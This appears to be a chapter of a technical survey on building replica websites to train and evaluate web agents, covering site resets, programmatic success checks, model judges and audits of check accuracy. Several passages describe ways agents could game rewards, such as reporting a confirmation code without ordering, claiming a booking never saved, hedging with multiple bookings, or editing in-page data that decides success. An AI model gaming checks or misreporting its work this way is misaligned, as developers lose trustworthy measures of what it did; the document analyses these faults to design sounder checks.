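Echoverse tests its sites more thoroughly. Pandya and colleagues write a few scenarios, tasks and features by hand, and a pipeline of coding agents expands them into a specification. The agents then turn the specification into machine-checkable claims about the site's pages, data and behaviour. One claim for a lodging site might be that the guest count on the booking form appears in the stored booking. The agents write the app only after they have written these claims, using a React interface, a Python backend and a SQLite database.

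The agents have four roles. Builders write the app, its data and its tasks. Verifiers test each claim by operating the interface and reading the database behind it. Triagers group failures that seem to have the same cause and decide which part of the software needs to change. Fixers make the repair, test it and undo it if it breaks something else. This means the agent that wrote a feature is never the only one to judge whether it works. People supervise the whole process.

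A site moves on when at least 95% of its claims hold and it has no open blockers. The remaining failures go into a record that separates minor risks from blockers. The rule about blockers is needed because a site can pass nearly all of its claims and still fail at many of its workflows. If a booking depends on ten claims, each with an independent 95% chance of holding, all ten hold only about 60% of the time, though real faults cluster more than this example assumes.

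The second phase therefore tests the tasks themselves. The agents write tasks about records that exist in the database, and verifiers check whether each task is plausible, whether its difficulty rating is right and whether the site allows it. For this last check, a verifier operates the interface and also reads the source code and the database to distinguish an impossible task from a hard one. The agents repair whatever fails and repeat the process until at least 95% of the surviving tasks pass. They can reach this threshold by dropping tasks as well as by repairing them.

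Wang and colleagues instead filter tasks by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt each one several times, then removing those it never solves. This catches impossible tasks, but it also removes possible ones that are too hard for that model. Pandya and colleagues avoid this problem by not using the models they train and test to decide which tasks to keep. But their check relies on a verifier agent to read the code correctly.

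### Giving each rollout its own copy

The simplest way to undo an agent's changes is to throw away the data it changed. Echoverse does this by giving every rollout its own copy of the database, which is easy because SQLite keeps a database in a single file. When the builders change the starting data, they regenerate the master copy and test it again, so that the tasks still match the site.

Large applications often keep data in more than one place. GitLab, for instance, stores its code repositories as files outside its main database, so restoring the database alone would not undo an agent's code changes. WebArena packages its sites in Docker containers, which hold an application and everything it needs to run, and provides scripts that reset the sites to a fixed starting state.

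In REAL, an agent or developer resets a site by visiting an address that ends in "/clear", which empties the local storage. Each browser has its own storage, so rollouts in separate browsers don't interfere with each other. However, REAL allows some agents to run their own code in the page as well as click and type, and such an agent could edit the data that determines whether it succeeded.

CUA-Gym-Hub keeps its data behind a web interface and labels each rollout with a session number. Every change, file upload and reset applies only to its own session, so many agents can use the same running app at once without seeing each other's changes.

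| Replicas | Number | Starting point | Where the data lives | How a rollout starts afresh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebArena | 4 main sites, plus tools | Open-source applications | The applications' own storage | Scripts reset the containers |
| REAL | 11 | Well-known consumer sites | Browser's local storage | Visit "/clear" |
| VeriEnv | 149 | Screenshots | Database | Generated reset script |
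| CUA-Gym-Hub | 94 | Documentation and screenshots | Session data behind a web interface | New session with its own data |
| AutoWebWorld | 29 | Finite state machine | Variables in the web page's code | Return to the machine's first state |
| Echoverse | 10 apps, 2 sets of small sites | Workflows and claims | SQLite database | New copy of the database |

A reset can appear to work and still change the task. Some VeriEnv sites filled their databases with random data and didn't save the random seed, the number that determines which data comes out. After a reset, such a site looked the same but had different records. One task asks for the cheapest apartment in Columbus, Ohio, and the stored answer would be wrong if the reset had created new listings. Chae and colleagues found this was the most common cause of wrong verdicts on their sites. They could correct it by rerunning the program that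 produced the answer.

Before training, a developer can check whether resets are exact by resetting the site twice and comparing the database after each reset. A stronger test also replays the same clicks after each reset and compares the resulting data.

### Repairing the site before training on its failures

Some faults appear only when an agent starts working on the site, so Pandya and colleagues treat every failed rollout as a possible sign of a fault in the site, the task or the check, as well as in the agent. They send failures back to the verifiers and triagers, who check whether the agent could have reached the goal through the interface and whether the records named in the task exist. They count a failure as evidence of what the agent can't do only if it passes this review.

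EchoStay had a faulty guest-count control that kept the default number, so bookings that required a particular number of guests could fail even when the agent did everything else correctly. Agents could complete only 48% of these bookings before the repair and 78% after it. The repair recovered 15 of the 24 bookings that the control had blocked.

The forum's problem was more obvious because agents solved none of the 37 tasks in one set. After the fixers corrected the interface and made the pages load faster, agents solved 36. When every task in a set fails, the failures are much more likely to share a cause than to come from separate gaps in the agent's skill, so the triagers look at them all together. On EchoForge, a site for software projects, the backend could carry out an action that the interface had no control for. Testing the backend alone would have missed this.

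Such faults make training less effective. In imitation learning, the developer discards failed rollouts, so a task that the site makes impossible contributes no examples. In group-relative reinforcement learning, if all eight attempts at a task fail, the agent learns nothing from them and the computing time is wasted. An unreliable control can do more harm. Attempts that avoid it succeed more often, so the agent may learn to avoid a feature that works on live sites.

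Simplifying every control that agents find difficult will make the replica too easy, because live sites are full of awkward controls. Pandya and colleagues point out that a person might easily set the guest count with a control that an agent fails to operate, in which case the fault may lie partly with the agent. For date pickers, they build many versions so that the agent has to learn them.

To tell whether the agent needs practice or the site needs repair, a developer can operate the control with a script or by hand and check whether the right value reaches the database. If it doesn't, the site needs repair. When the cause is unclear, Pandya and colleagues prefer to repair the site, because they think a missing task does less harm than one that teaches the wrong lesson. They also forbid whoever makes the repairs to reduce a task's requirements just to raise the pass rate.

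Pandya and colleagues report that two rounds of repair on EchoStay raised the score of the model trained on it from 16.2% to 38.5%. It is hard to tell how much of this gain came from better training, because the repairs changed the site, the tasks and the checks together. Each model was also tested on its own version of the site, so the second was tested on fewer broken tasks. In the main results, the 9B model scored 20.5% on EchoStay before any training on the Echoverse tasks, higher than the trained model's score on the first version. This suggests that faults in the first version lowered the trained model's score, although poor training data could have done so too. They argue that the effect of a single repair isn't well defined, because a repaired site makes new tasks possible. Testing both models on the repaired site would still have shown how much the better training data helped.

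## Writing the success check

Once a replica works, the developer needs a programmatic check for each task. This code uses stored data, the agent's answer or the browser's requests to determine whether the agent succeeded. The choice of source limits what the check can establish. The correct figure in an answer is good evidence that the agent found last month's spending, but the words "your room is booked" don't show that the agent booked a room.

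### Answers, addresses and page content

WebArena's original checks read three things: the agent's answer, the address of the page where it stopped, and the content of the site. For questions, Zhou and colleagues prepared a reference answer for each task and compared the agent's answer with it in one of three ways:

- **Exact match.** The answer must be identical to the reference. This suits a question with a short, standard answer, such as which customer has cancelled the most orders ("Samantha Jones").
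- **Must include.** The answer must contain the reference somewhere. When the task asks for the name and email address that go with a phone number, the check looks for both and ignores the wording around them.
- **Fuzzy match.** GPT-4 decides whether the answer means the same as the reference, so "2 hour 58 minutes" can match "2h58min".

Exact matching can reject a correct answer, because "The customer is Samantha Jones" isn't identical to "Samantha Jones". Checking only that the answer contains the right text can accept a useless one, such as the shop's whole customer list. Fuzzy matching allows for different wording, and Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-4 did it almost perfectly, but it makes the check depend on a language model again.

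For navigation tasks, the check compares the agent's final URL with the expected one. One task asks the agent to open the merge requests (proposed code changes) assigned to the user, so the final URL must be the one for GitLab's merge request list filtered by that user's name. A match shows that the agent reached the page, but not that it read or understood anything there. The check can also reject a correct rollout if the site shows the same list at a slightly different URL.

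For tasks that create or edit something, a locator fetches the relevant content and the check looks for keywords in it. One task is to post a question about whether you need a car in New York. The locator finds the latest post, and the check requires "/f/nyc" in its address and "a car in NYC" in its text. This locator is a short script that selects an element of the page, so if someone renames that element, the script stops working and a correct post fails the check. In other tasks, the locator queries the site's database or API, so it doesn't depend on the page layout. A database query can also reach records that no page displays.

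Some WebArena tasks are deliberately impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't publish. The expected answer is "N/A", which tests whether the agent makes up a number but also gives credit to an agent that gave up. When Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to stop at impossible tasks, it wrongly declared 54.9% of the possible ones impossible. An agent with that habit would earn reward on many impossible tasks without having looked for the answer.

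### Structured answers and network requests

*Welcome to WebArena-Verified* introduces a version of the WebArena benchmark revised by ServiceNow, a business software company. This version keeps the original sites, but people reviewed every task, reference answer and check.

The agent now has to return a structured record instead of free text. The record states the type of operation (retrieving data, changing data or navigating), a status and any data the agent found. The check converts each value to a standard form for its type and then requires an exact match. In one task, the agent reports the number of successful orders for each month from January to May 2023. The sample answer mixes "Jan" and "Feb" with "March" and "April". The check converts them all to full month names in lower case, and they then match the reference without a language model's help.

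Making the agent state the operation also catches a mistake the original checks missed. If a task asks for data and the agent only opens the right page, the original check could pass the agent because it looked only at the address. The new check fails the agent because it reported navigating instead of retrieving. The status field has separate codes for "not found" and "permission denied", so an agent that gives up also has to give the right reason.

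ServiceNow had to change the tasks as well as the checks to make exact matching possible. Its *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* describes adding an explicit output format to the instruction and rephrasing requests so that they produce data a program can verify. This is a sensible trade-off for a benchmark, but people rarely specify an output format when they ask for help, so an agent trained this way practises on tidier requests than it will get in use.

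For navigation and changes to data, the new checks inspect the requests that the browser sent to the site. The browser saves them in an HTTP Archive file, a standard log of requests and responses. ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation* gives examples of what a check can require:

- The last page load went to a particular product and returned status 200, the code for a normal response.
- A request for a sales report covered 1 to 28 February 2023. The check ignores the session number and timestamp, which differ on every visit.
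- The browser opened the checkout page from the shopping cart.

Request checks still work after a designer moves a button or renames a page element. A developer who fixes a faulty check can also rescore old rollouts from their logs without running the site again.

But according to ServiceNow's documentation, a check can't use the requests to confirm how a page looked, what text appeared on it or what data the browser held in memory. Replicas such as the REAL copies keep their data in the browser, so an agent can change it without sending a request that records the change.

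What the browser requested may differ from what the server stored. For example, a booking site can return status 200 with a page that says the room is no longer available. The paper *WebArena Verified* describes verifying backend state for tasks that change data, but the released documentation describes checks on requests. To confirm that a change was saved, a developer should also query the database.

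Requiring the agent to come from the cart has a different drawback, because it tests the route as well as the result, and an agent that typed the checkout address directly would fail. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) adapted the checks to score the task's outcome, because the agents they tested call a site's programming interface and don't leave the usual browser traces. They also left out tasks they couldn't evaluate, such as drafting a message without submitting it, which often leaves nothing in the database for a check to find.

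### A booking task worked through

Suppose the task is "Book Harbour Loft for four guests from 12 to 15 June". The user has account number 7, Harbour Loft is listing 12, and the site's date is fixed at 1 June 2026. The user already has one booking there, for July:

| Booking | User | Listing | Check-in | Check-out | Guests | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 501 | 7 | 12 | 2026-07-03 | 2026-07-05 | 4 | confirmed |

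The required change is one new row with the June dates, four guests and the status "confirmed". The July booking shows why it helps to compare the data before and after the rollout. A check that only looked for a booking by user 7 for four people at Harbour Loft would pass before the agent had done anything. This one looks only at new rows:

```
new_rows = bookings at the end whose number did not exist at the start

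correct = rows in new_rows where
    user = 7 and listing = 12
    and check_in = 2026-06-12 and check_out = 2026-06-15
    and guests = 4 and status = "confirmed"

if new_rows has exactly one row and correct has exactly one row:
    return success
else:
    return failure
```

The table applies it to four rollouts. The middle column shows the state difference, which is the list of changes in the site's data from before the rollout to after it.

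| What the agent did | State difference | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Booked the room correctly | Booking 502 added, with 4 guests | Success |
| Left the guest count at its default of 2 | Booking 502 added, with 2 guests | Failure |
| Filled in the form, never pressed the final button and reported that the room was booked | None | Failure |
| Booked the room correctly but also cancelled the July booking | Booking 502 added, with 4 guests; booking 501 changed to "cancelled" | Success, because the check looks only at new rows |

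The other kinds of check would do worse on the same rollouts. If the agent reports success every time, a check that reads only its answer accepts all four. A check on the address of the confirmation page rejects the unsaved booking, but it accepts the one for two guests. A request check can read the guest count in the submitted form, so it rejects both of these bookings. It would still accept a booking that the server received but failed to save.

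The database check is still right only if the developer lists every field that matters. If the line about guests were missing, the check would accept the booking for two people every time, and the reward would not train the agent to set the guest count.

### Whether extra changes should fail a task

The cancelled July booking is the hardest of the four cases. The agent did what the user asked and also did something the user would be angry about. Let Δ be the set of all changes in the data, C the changes that the task requires, and A the other changes that the developer is willing to allow. There are then two possible rules:

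tolerant rule: C ⊆ Δ

strict rule: C ⊆ Δ and Δ ⊆ C ∪ A

The tolerant rule requires only that every necessary change was made. The strict rule also requires every other change to be on the allowed list.

Pandya and colleagues use the tolerant rule in Echoverse. Their example is an agent that stars an email while marking it as read, which is too minor to count as a failure. Software also makes changes of its own. Saving a booking may block the dates in a calendar, record a payment and notify the host, so a strict rule with an empty allowed list would fail every correct booking. A developer can find these changes by completing the task once and reading the state difference, but another route may produce different ones. For example, an agent that finds the room by searching may add a line to the user's search history, while one that opens it from a saved list doesn't.

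However, the tolerant rule also accepts extra changes that do damage. One WebArena task is to delete the reviews written by a scammer named Yoke. Under a tolerant rule, an agent that deleted every review in the shop would pass, because Yoke's reviews would be among them. In group-relative training, that rollout would get the same reward as one that deleted only Yoke's reviews. If deleting everything is also easier, it will pass the check more often, and training will make it more common.

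Tolerance also lets an agent hedge. If it isn't sure about the guest count, it could make separate bookings for two, three and four people, and one of them would match. The pseudocode above prevents this by allowing only one new booking.

A reasonable compromise is to forbid unexpected changes only in the records that matter. For the booking task, the check could forbid changes to existing bookings and any extra bookings, while ignoring stars, search history and notifications. The developer then has to decide which records matter for each type of task, but doesn't have to predict every harmless change the software might make.

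Even a strict rule compares only the starting and final states. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit in CUA-Gym, where a check can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive sequence that recreates the same final state. For example, an agent could change the July booking to one guest and then back to four. The database would look the same afterwards, but on a live site the host might have received two confusing emails. If a replica logs each change, as Echoverse's health records app does for orders, a check could search the log for unnecessary changes like these.

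### Deriving the reference answer from the site

A success check needs the correct answer or the required change. Zhou and colleagues had people supply these for 812 tasks, but this is slow and expensive for the thousands of tasks that training requires. In VeriEnv, Chae and colleagues have a language model write a validation program along with each task, and the program gets the answer from the site's own data.

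In their task about the cheapest apartment in Columbus, Ohio, the agent has to sort the listings by price, then give the first one's name and minimum monthly price. The check comes about in four steps:

1. A language model writes the instruction and a short Python program that should find the answer.
2. The program uses the library that the coding agent built for the site. It searches for listings in Columbus, sorts them by price and keeps only the first result.
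3. The system runs the program, which returns the listing's number, name and minimum price. If the program can't complete the search, the task isn't valid.
4. The result becomes a condition on the agent's answer, such as that it must include "Reed-Hill Apartments".

Running the program therefore both tests the task and produces the reference. The reference comes from the replica's records rather than from the model's memory of the real site, where a different apartment may be the cheapest.

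The resulting check is still only as good as its conditions. The apartment task asks for a name and a price. If the check looked only for the name, an agent could report the wrong price and pass. If two apartments shared the lowest price, the program would keep whichever came first, and the check could fail an agent that named the other.

The program also reaches the data through the Python library, so it can succeed even when the website's search box is broken. Because a model wrote both the instruction and the program, the same misunderstanding of the task may appear in both. If the program sorts by each building's lowest rent when the website sorts by average rent, it will run without errors and store the wrong answer.

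### Separating the goal state from the check

When a task changes data, an author who writes both the solution and the check can also make the mistake of checking for details specific to that solution. Suppose a coding agent writes a script that creates the finished booking by adding row 502 directly to the database, with the payment type "test". The same agent then bases the check on that script and looks for row 502 with the payment type "test". The check passes on the state the script created, but it would reject a correct booking made through the website, which would have a different payment type.

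Wang and colleagues designed CUA-Gym to prevent this error, in which the check tests how its author built the solution instead of whether someone completed the task. They split the work between two agents:

- The **Generator** reads the task and writes two scripts. One builds the starting state on one virtual machine, and the other creates the finished state on a second. For the booking task, the finished state would include the new June booking.
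- The **Discriminator** writes the check. It sees the instruction and both resulting states, but it runs in a separate environment with no access to the Generator's scripts or working files. It has to break the task into smaller requirements and work out how to test each one. (The check returns a number between 0 and 1, so it can also award partial credit.)

A third agent, the Orchestrator, runs the check on the starting and finished states. If the check gives the same result for both, the Orchestrator sends the other two agents back for another round. This catches checks that accept everything or nothing, as well as tasks that are already complete at the start, such as turning off notifications that are already off. A check based on the state difference would reject every correct attempt at such a task, because there is nothing to change.

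Distinguishing the starting state from the finished state is an easy test to pass, however. A check that only counts bookings would pass, since the finished state has one more, but it would also accept a booking for the wrong dates or the wrong number of guests. A developer can make the test harder by adding states that are nearly right. In the worked example, these could include the booking for two guests, which the check should reject, and the one with the July cancellation, which it should handle according to the developer's chosen rule.

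The separation between the agents isn't complete either. The Discriminator sees the finished state, so it could still copy an accidental detail, such as the number 502, into the check. Wang and colleagues scan the code for forbidden patterns and filter the finished tasks using several language model votes on points such as clarity and how easily an agent could cheat. The trial attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, used to remove tasks it never solves, also show whether the reward matches real success. Wang and colleagues accept that some loose checks will remain.

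### Using a model only for the comparison

Pandya and colleagues also take their references from the database, but a language model makes the final comparison. Echoverse has three types of task:

- For a **reading task**, the reference is an answer that a query retrieved from the starting database when the system generated the task. The model compares the agent's answer with it.
- For a **writing task**, the reference is a description of the required change. The model compares it with the state difference, which a standard tool writes out as a list of database commands that add, edit or delete rows.
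- For a **task that does both**, the system makes both comparisons and takes the lower score:

score = min(answer score, change score)

Each score is 0 or 1, so when a task has two parts, the agent has to get both right. If the task is to book the cheapest room and report the total price, an agent that books the right room but reports the wrong price scores 0.

The Echoverse model receives an observed result and a correct one, and only has to check whether they match. It doesn't receive the screenshots, the agent's actions or the agent's account of what it did. A judge on a live site has to decide whether the task succeeded from the record of a whole rollout, perhaps fifty steps long. On a task that changes the site's data, claiming success can't help the agent, because the claim isn't in the model's input. For example, if the agent reports a booking it never saved, the state difference is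 still empty.

The narrow question also makes the call cheap enough to run on every rollout. The reinforcement learning run used GPT-4.1 for this call, which isn't an especially strong model by current standards. Pandya and colleagues argue that the call is reliable mainly because the model has so little to decide.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, leave more of the judgment to a model. Their agents call software tools instead of clicking through websites. Code compares the database before and after each attempt, and a model then reads the code's findings and the record of the agent's actions. They argue that code alone is fragile because a synthetic environment may save a change incompletely or time out, and the record can help explain what went wrong. But the record also shows the model the agent's own account, which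 Echoverse keeps out of its comparison of database changes.

Echoverse still needs a model because a correct result can take many forms. The database may hold a price of $287.62 while the page shows $288, and an agent that reports $288 is correct. Similarly, a file size of 157,286,400 bytes is the same as 150 MB. Code can handle cases like these if someone writes a rule for each, as ServiceNow did for dates and currencies. Free text is harder to check with rules. If the task is to tell a colleague that the user will be late, the message could be worded in hundreds of ways, and no list of keywords would cover them all.

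The instructions to the model therefore become part of the check, and like code, they can contain mistakes. Pandya and colleagues publish theirs in full. For writing tasks, the model should give 1 if all the required changes are present, and 0 if none are present or the changes are completely wrong. The booking for two guests fits neither description, because the listing and dates are right but the guest count is wrong. The model will probably give it 0, since the instructions elsewhere tell it to focus on the required changes. The scoring guide would cover this case explicitly if it defined 0 as "anything else".

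The instructions for reading tasks allow small differences in counts if the way the page displays or divides results could explain them, so an agent that miscounts 42 unread emails as 41 might pass. They also accept answers with more information than necessary, which raises the same problem as WebArena's "must include" rule. Because the agent writes the answer, it also has some opportunity to influence the model on these tasks.

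A developer can reduce these risks by using the model only for checks that code can't perform. In the booking task, the listing, dates, guest count and status all have exact values, so the pseudocode above can test them without a model. If the task also asked the agent to send the host a friendly message about arriving late, code could confirm that the message reached the right person, and the model would only have to judge the wording.

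## Measuring how often the checks are wrong

A programmatic check always gives the same verdict for the same data, but that verdict can be wrong every time. If the stored answer to a task has the wrong price, the check rejects every agent that finds the right one. A model judge's mistakes vary more between similar rollouts, so some of them average out, whereas a faulty check's mistakes don't and can make the results for a whole task unreliable.

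A check that rejects every correct attempt wastes the task, but one that accepts a shortcut is worse because the agent can learn to exploit the fault during training, as Pandya and colleagues warn. Developers therefore need to know t, the share of real successes that the check accepts, and f, the share of failures that it accepts, but published audits rarely report both.

### A small audit of generated checks

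The four students who rated VeriEnv's sites for Chae and colleagues also judged whether an agent could carry out each task as written, and whether the task's check gave the right verdict. They found that 90% of the tasks were possible and 76% of the checks were correct. All the checks, including the incorrect ones, were repeatable.

The sample was small, with 30 cases and two students rating each. The 76% probably means 23 of the 30, or 76.7% rounded down. A standard way to find the uncertainty in such a share is the Wilson interval:

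interval = [p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed share, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p̂ = 23/30 and n = 30, the interval runs from 59% to 88%. We use the 30 cases rather than the 60 ratings because two ratings of the same case aren't independent evidence. Using n = 60 would wrongly narrow the interval to between 65% and 86%. The calculation assumes the 30 cases are a random sample of the 7,400 tasks.

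The students' average Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement in which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.61. If that average holds for the ratings of the checks, the two students in a pair disagreed on about four of the 30 cases, which is a lot compared with the seven or so checks that were wrong.

Chae and colleagues don't separate checks that accept failures from checks that reject successes. The most common cause of error is a reset that loses the random seed and changes a site's records. An agent that reads the new listings correctly then gives an answer that doesn't match the stored one, and the check rejects it. A wrong answer could still match the stored one by luck, but most of these errors should be rejected successes. Rejected successes deprive VeriEnv of demonstrations but don't teach the agent wrong actions.

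Chae and colleagues defend the checks as a conservative foundation because anyone can read the rules and reproduce a verdict. This makes a fault easier to repair once someone notices it, but a faulty check can run without errors, so the fault may go unnoticed.

### Faults in WebArena's tasks and checks

WebArena's checks have had more scrutiny because many groups test their agents on the benchmark. Andreux, Bakler and colleagues at H Company (2025), in *Surfer 2*, reviewed it by hand while testing the company's agent. They corrected 71 of the 812 tasks, or 8.7%.

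Some of these corrections only fixed spelling, such as "canlled" for "cancelled", or made the wording consistent. The more serious ones changed what counted as a right answer. One task expected 24 orders when the site had 21, so an agent that counted correctly would have failed. The agent scored 69.6% with the corrections and 67.4% without them, a difference of about 18 tasks.

Andreux and colleagues also describe checks that accept wrong answers. Only 45 tasks require an exact match, while 176 use the "must include" rule, which can accept 121 when the correct count is 21 because "121" contains "21". They replaced both text comparisons with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges, which they say penalises these false successes and forgives harmless differences in wording. Their two scores don't show how many wrong answers the old method accepted, because the judges compared the text for both.

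Some wrong verdicts come from the site's data rather than from the rule, so correcting the reference answers doesn't fix them. Andreux and colleagues warn that changes left over from one WebArena rollout can affect the outcome of a later task. A check may then accept work that an earlier agent did, or reject a correct answer because the records have changed.

ServiceNow's WebArena Verified was a more thorough revision, but when Chow and colleagues tested their own agent on it, they still judged 42 of 623 single-site tasks (6.7%) to be bad or impossible. In these tasks, the instruction was ambiguous or incomplete, or even a capable agent couldn't have completed the task reliably. The figure counts faulty tasks rather than wrong verdicts, and another team might classify some tasks differently.

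Chow and colleagues also describe a check that rejects a correct result because of how the agent reached it. To confirm a new forum post, WebArena Verified may require the browser to submit a particular form and receive a reply with status 302, which redirects the browser to another page. Their agent creates the post without submitting that form in the benchmark's browser, so the check counts the attempt as a failure.

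An agent that clicks and types will usually submit the same form a person would, so it should run into this problem less often. The problem could still occur on a site with two ways to post, such as a quick-reply box and a full editor, if each sends a different request.

Chow and colleagues scored outcomes instead. For navigation tasks, they went to the target page by hand, found information that appeared only there and required the agent to report it. They also gave an agent credit if its rollout passed any check suited to its way of working. This recovers missed successes, but each extra check is another chance to accept a failure. If two checks each accept 3% of failures and their errors are independent, an agent that has to pass only one will get credit for about 6% of its failures.

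### Successes that the original checks missed

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, October 2026) gives the most detailed count of successes that the checks missed. It tested GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks, with a limit of 15 or 25 steps and with or without a written guide to the workflow. In all four settings, the model also kept a running summary of its progress. The original WebArena checks scored the rollouts, and people then re-examined every rejected one.

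| Setting | Accepted by the check | Missed successes | Total after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 steps, no guide | 49 | 9 | 58 |
| 15 steps, guide | 49 | 12 | 61 |
| 25 steps, no guide | 43 | 14 | 57 |
| 25 steps, guide | 51 | 12 | 63 |
| All four | 192 | 47 | 239 |

The checks missed 47 of the 239 successes, or about 20%. Of the 468 rollouts they rejected, about one in ten was a real success.

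The reviewers changed a verdict only when the evidence showed that the agent had met the task's requirements. They relied first on the site's data, then on screenshots and the record of actions, and never let the model's notes override this evidence. In the best setting, the model wrote in its notes that the task was 100% complete in seven of the 102 rollouts that remained failures.

Many of the missed successes were correct answers in the wrong format, or changes that the check didn't detect. In others, the agent did the work but ended the rollout in a way the test software couldn't process. For example, on a task asking for the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport, the agent had an answer of about 3 hours 24 minutes by its fourth step, but then produced several invalid final actions. A stricter reviewer might say that an agent hasn't finished until it delivers its answer,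 so the count of 47 depends partly on how success is defined. But the reviewers were strict about unfinished work. When an agent entered the dates for a February sales report but didn't run it, they left the verdict as a failure.

The errors also distorted comparisons between settings. According to the original checks, allowing 25 steps instead of 15 without the guide lowered the number of successes from 49 to 43. After the review, the counts were 58 and 57, so most of the apparent harm came from the checks. A developer who relied on the original scores could have drawn the wrong conclusion about how many steps to allow. With 15 steps, the guide seemed to make no difference under the original checks, but after the review it led to three more successes. Each setting had only one rollout per task, so a gap of three could easily be chance.

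Training could distort scores in the same way. If an agent learns to phrase its answers in the form the checks accept, its score will rise even if it gets no better at using websites.

Gan and colleagues re-examined only the rejected rollouts, so their corrections could only raise the scores. The 192 accepted rollouts may include false successes, and this affects both rates. Suppose x of the accepted rollouts were really failures. The reviewers confirmed 421 other failures, so:

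t = (192 − x) / (239 − x)

f = x / (421 + x)

If x is 0, t is 80% and f is 0. If x is 20, t falls to about 79%, f rises to 4.5%, and about one in ten accepted rollouts is false. The 80% is therefore an upper limit on t, and the review gives no estimate of f, which measures the more dangerous kind of error for training.

According to Gan and colleagues, AgentRewardBench, a 2025 benchmark of automatic judges for web agents, also found that rule-based checks can undercount successes. The size of the undercount depends partly on the agent, because an agent that writes long answers will fail an exact match more often than one that writes short answers.

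### Why agreement is not accuracy

Ishmam and Marino (2026) report a much higher figure in *TIMEWARP*. They built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs that mostly imitate different periods of the web. The agent finishes a task by sending the user an answer, and for 229 of the 231 goals, code compares this answer with a reference. On rollouts by GPT-5, the code's verdict matched that of a GPT-5.1 judge 99.87% of the time, which corresponds to a single disagreement.

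Nearly all of these rollouts were successes. GPT-5 worked from plans that people had refined, and the judge accepted 757 of its 768 attempts. A check that accepted everything would have agreed with the judge on 98.57% of them. At most 11 rollouts could show whether the code rejects failures, and 11 is too few to rule out a high error rate. When a check makes no errors on n failures, the 95% upper limit on its true error rate is:

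upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 11, the limit is about 24%. The code may be far better than that, but the agreement figure doesn't show it.

The code and the judge can also reach the same wrong verdict, because both compare the agent's answer with a reference for the same task, and that reference may be wrong. Ishmam and Marino corrected five reference answers while preparing the checks. Comparing the code with the judge wouldn't necessarily have revealed these mistakes.

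The shop's confirmation codes are another weakness. When the agent places an order, the site computes a code from the product and the chosen options, and the agent reports this code as its answer. In a single test, the right code is good evidence that the agent placed the right order, although it doesn't show whether the agent also ordered something else. But in training, the agent may attempt the same task many times, and the same order always produces the same code. The agent could learn to report the code without ordering anything, and both the program and the judge would accept the answer.

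Ishmam and Marino also compared the judge with a person on 200 randomly chosen rollouts, and the two agreed on 98.5%. This is better evidence of accuracy, but the judge's job was easy because it received the goal, the reference and the agent's answer, and only had to decide whether the answer was right. In a smaller set of test cases, the only disagreement was over three correct confirmation codes, which the judge rejected because they were in a different order, although the task didn't specify one.

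### Comparing checks with model judges

Some of the available figures measure programs and others measure judges, and the judges don't all receive the same information. The table includes measurements from earlier sections to show these differences.

| What was tested | Compared with | Sample | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VeriEnv's programs, by Chae and colleagues | Human ratings | 30 cases | 76% of checks correct |
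| Original WebArena checks, by Gan and colleagues | Human review of rejected rollouts | 660 rollouts | Accepted at most 80% of successes; share of failures accepted unknown |
| TimeWarp's code, by Ishmam and Marino | GPT-5.1 judge | Over 750 rollouts, nearly all successes | 99.87% agreement |
| TimeWarp's judge, which has a reference answer | Human verdicts | 200 rollouts | 98.5% agreement |
| Most accurate judge in OSReward | Human labels | 1,019 rollouts | Accepted 91.1% of successes and 11.1% of failures |
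| WebJudge with o4-mini, which has actions and screenshots | Human labels | 140 rollouts | Accepted 67% of successes and 22% of failures |
| Rule-based check on Android | Human labels | Same rollouts as the row below | 94.6% agreement |
| Three model judges on Android | Human labels | Same rollouts as the row above | 88.8% to 92.2% agreement |

The Android results from Wang, Gu and colleagues' study of mobile agents are the fairest comparison, because the check and the judges scored the same rollouts and were compared with the same human labels. The check beat the judges by 2.4 to 5.8 percentage points. This supports using a programmatic check where possible, but the lead is small enough that a few carelessly written checks could erase it.

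VeriEnv's 76% is the share of checks that are correct, not the share of rollouts that get the right verdict, so it doesn't show that programs are worse than judges. Suppose a check would reject every correct answer to a task, but the agent never finds one. All the agent's rollouts then get the right verdict, even though the check is faulty. The check starts giving wrong verdicts once the agent improves enough to solve the task.

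The results for TimeWarp's judge and WebJudge differ so much mainly because only TimeWarp's judge has a reference answer. Judges on live sites usually have to work without one, so WebJudge's figures are closer to what a developer there should expect. Ishmam and Marino consider their 98.5% figure for TimeWarp's judge consistent with earlier work on Online-Mind2Web, which they cite as finding that judges of web tasks are highly reliable. But WebJudge comes from that benchmark, and it accepted more than a fifth of failures in Rosset and colleagues' test.

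Andreux and colleagues put the error rate of language-model judges at 5% to 10%. They also found that a judge's verdicts varied substantially even with its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero, so they used several votes. Voting reduces random errors but does little about mistakes the judge makes every time.

### Auditing a check before training on it

Ishmam and Marino's method of preparing checks is a good one to follow, even if their agreement figure proves little. For each goal, a language model agent writes a check, three correct answers in different words, and three nearly correct answers. A second agent then looks for answers that the check would wrongly accept or reject. Finally, the system runs the check, which must accept the reference and the correct answers and reject the near misses and the answers to other tasks. People review the cases that the agents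 flag.

Their code also raises an error, instead of recording a 0, when a check crashes or its instructions are malformed. Otherwise, a broken check would look like a failed rollout, and the agent would be penalised for it.

For tasks that change stored data, a developer can use the same approach with database states as the examples. The table shows this for the earlier booking task, in which the user wants Harbour Loft for four guests from 12 to 15 June and already has a booking there in July.

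| Test | Example | Correct verdict | Fault it can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untouched state | Run the check before any booking, with an answer that claims success | Failure | The check counts the July booking or believes the answer |
| Goal state | Make the right booking through the website | Success | The check expects a value that the site doesn't produce |
| Near miss | Book for two guests, or leave on 14 June | Failure | The check ignores the guest count or the departure date |
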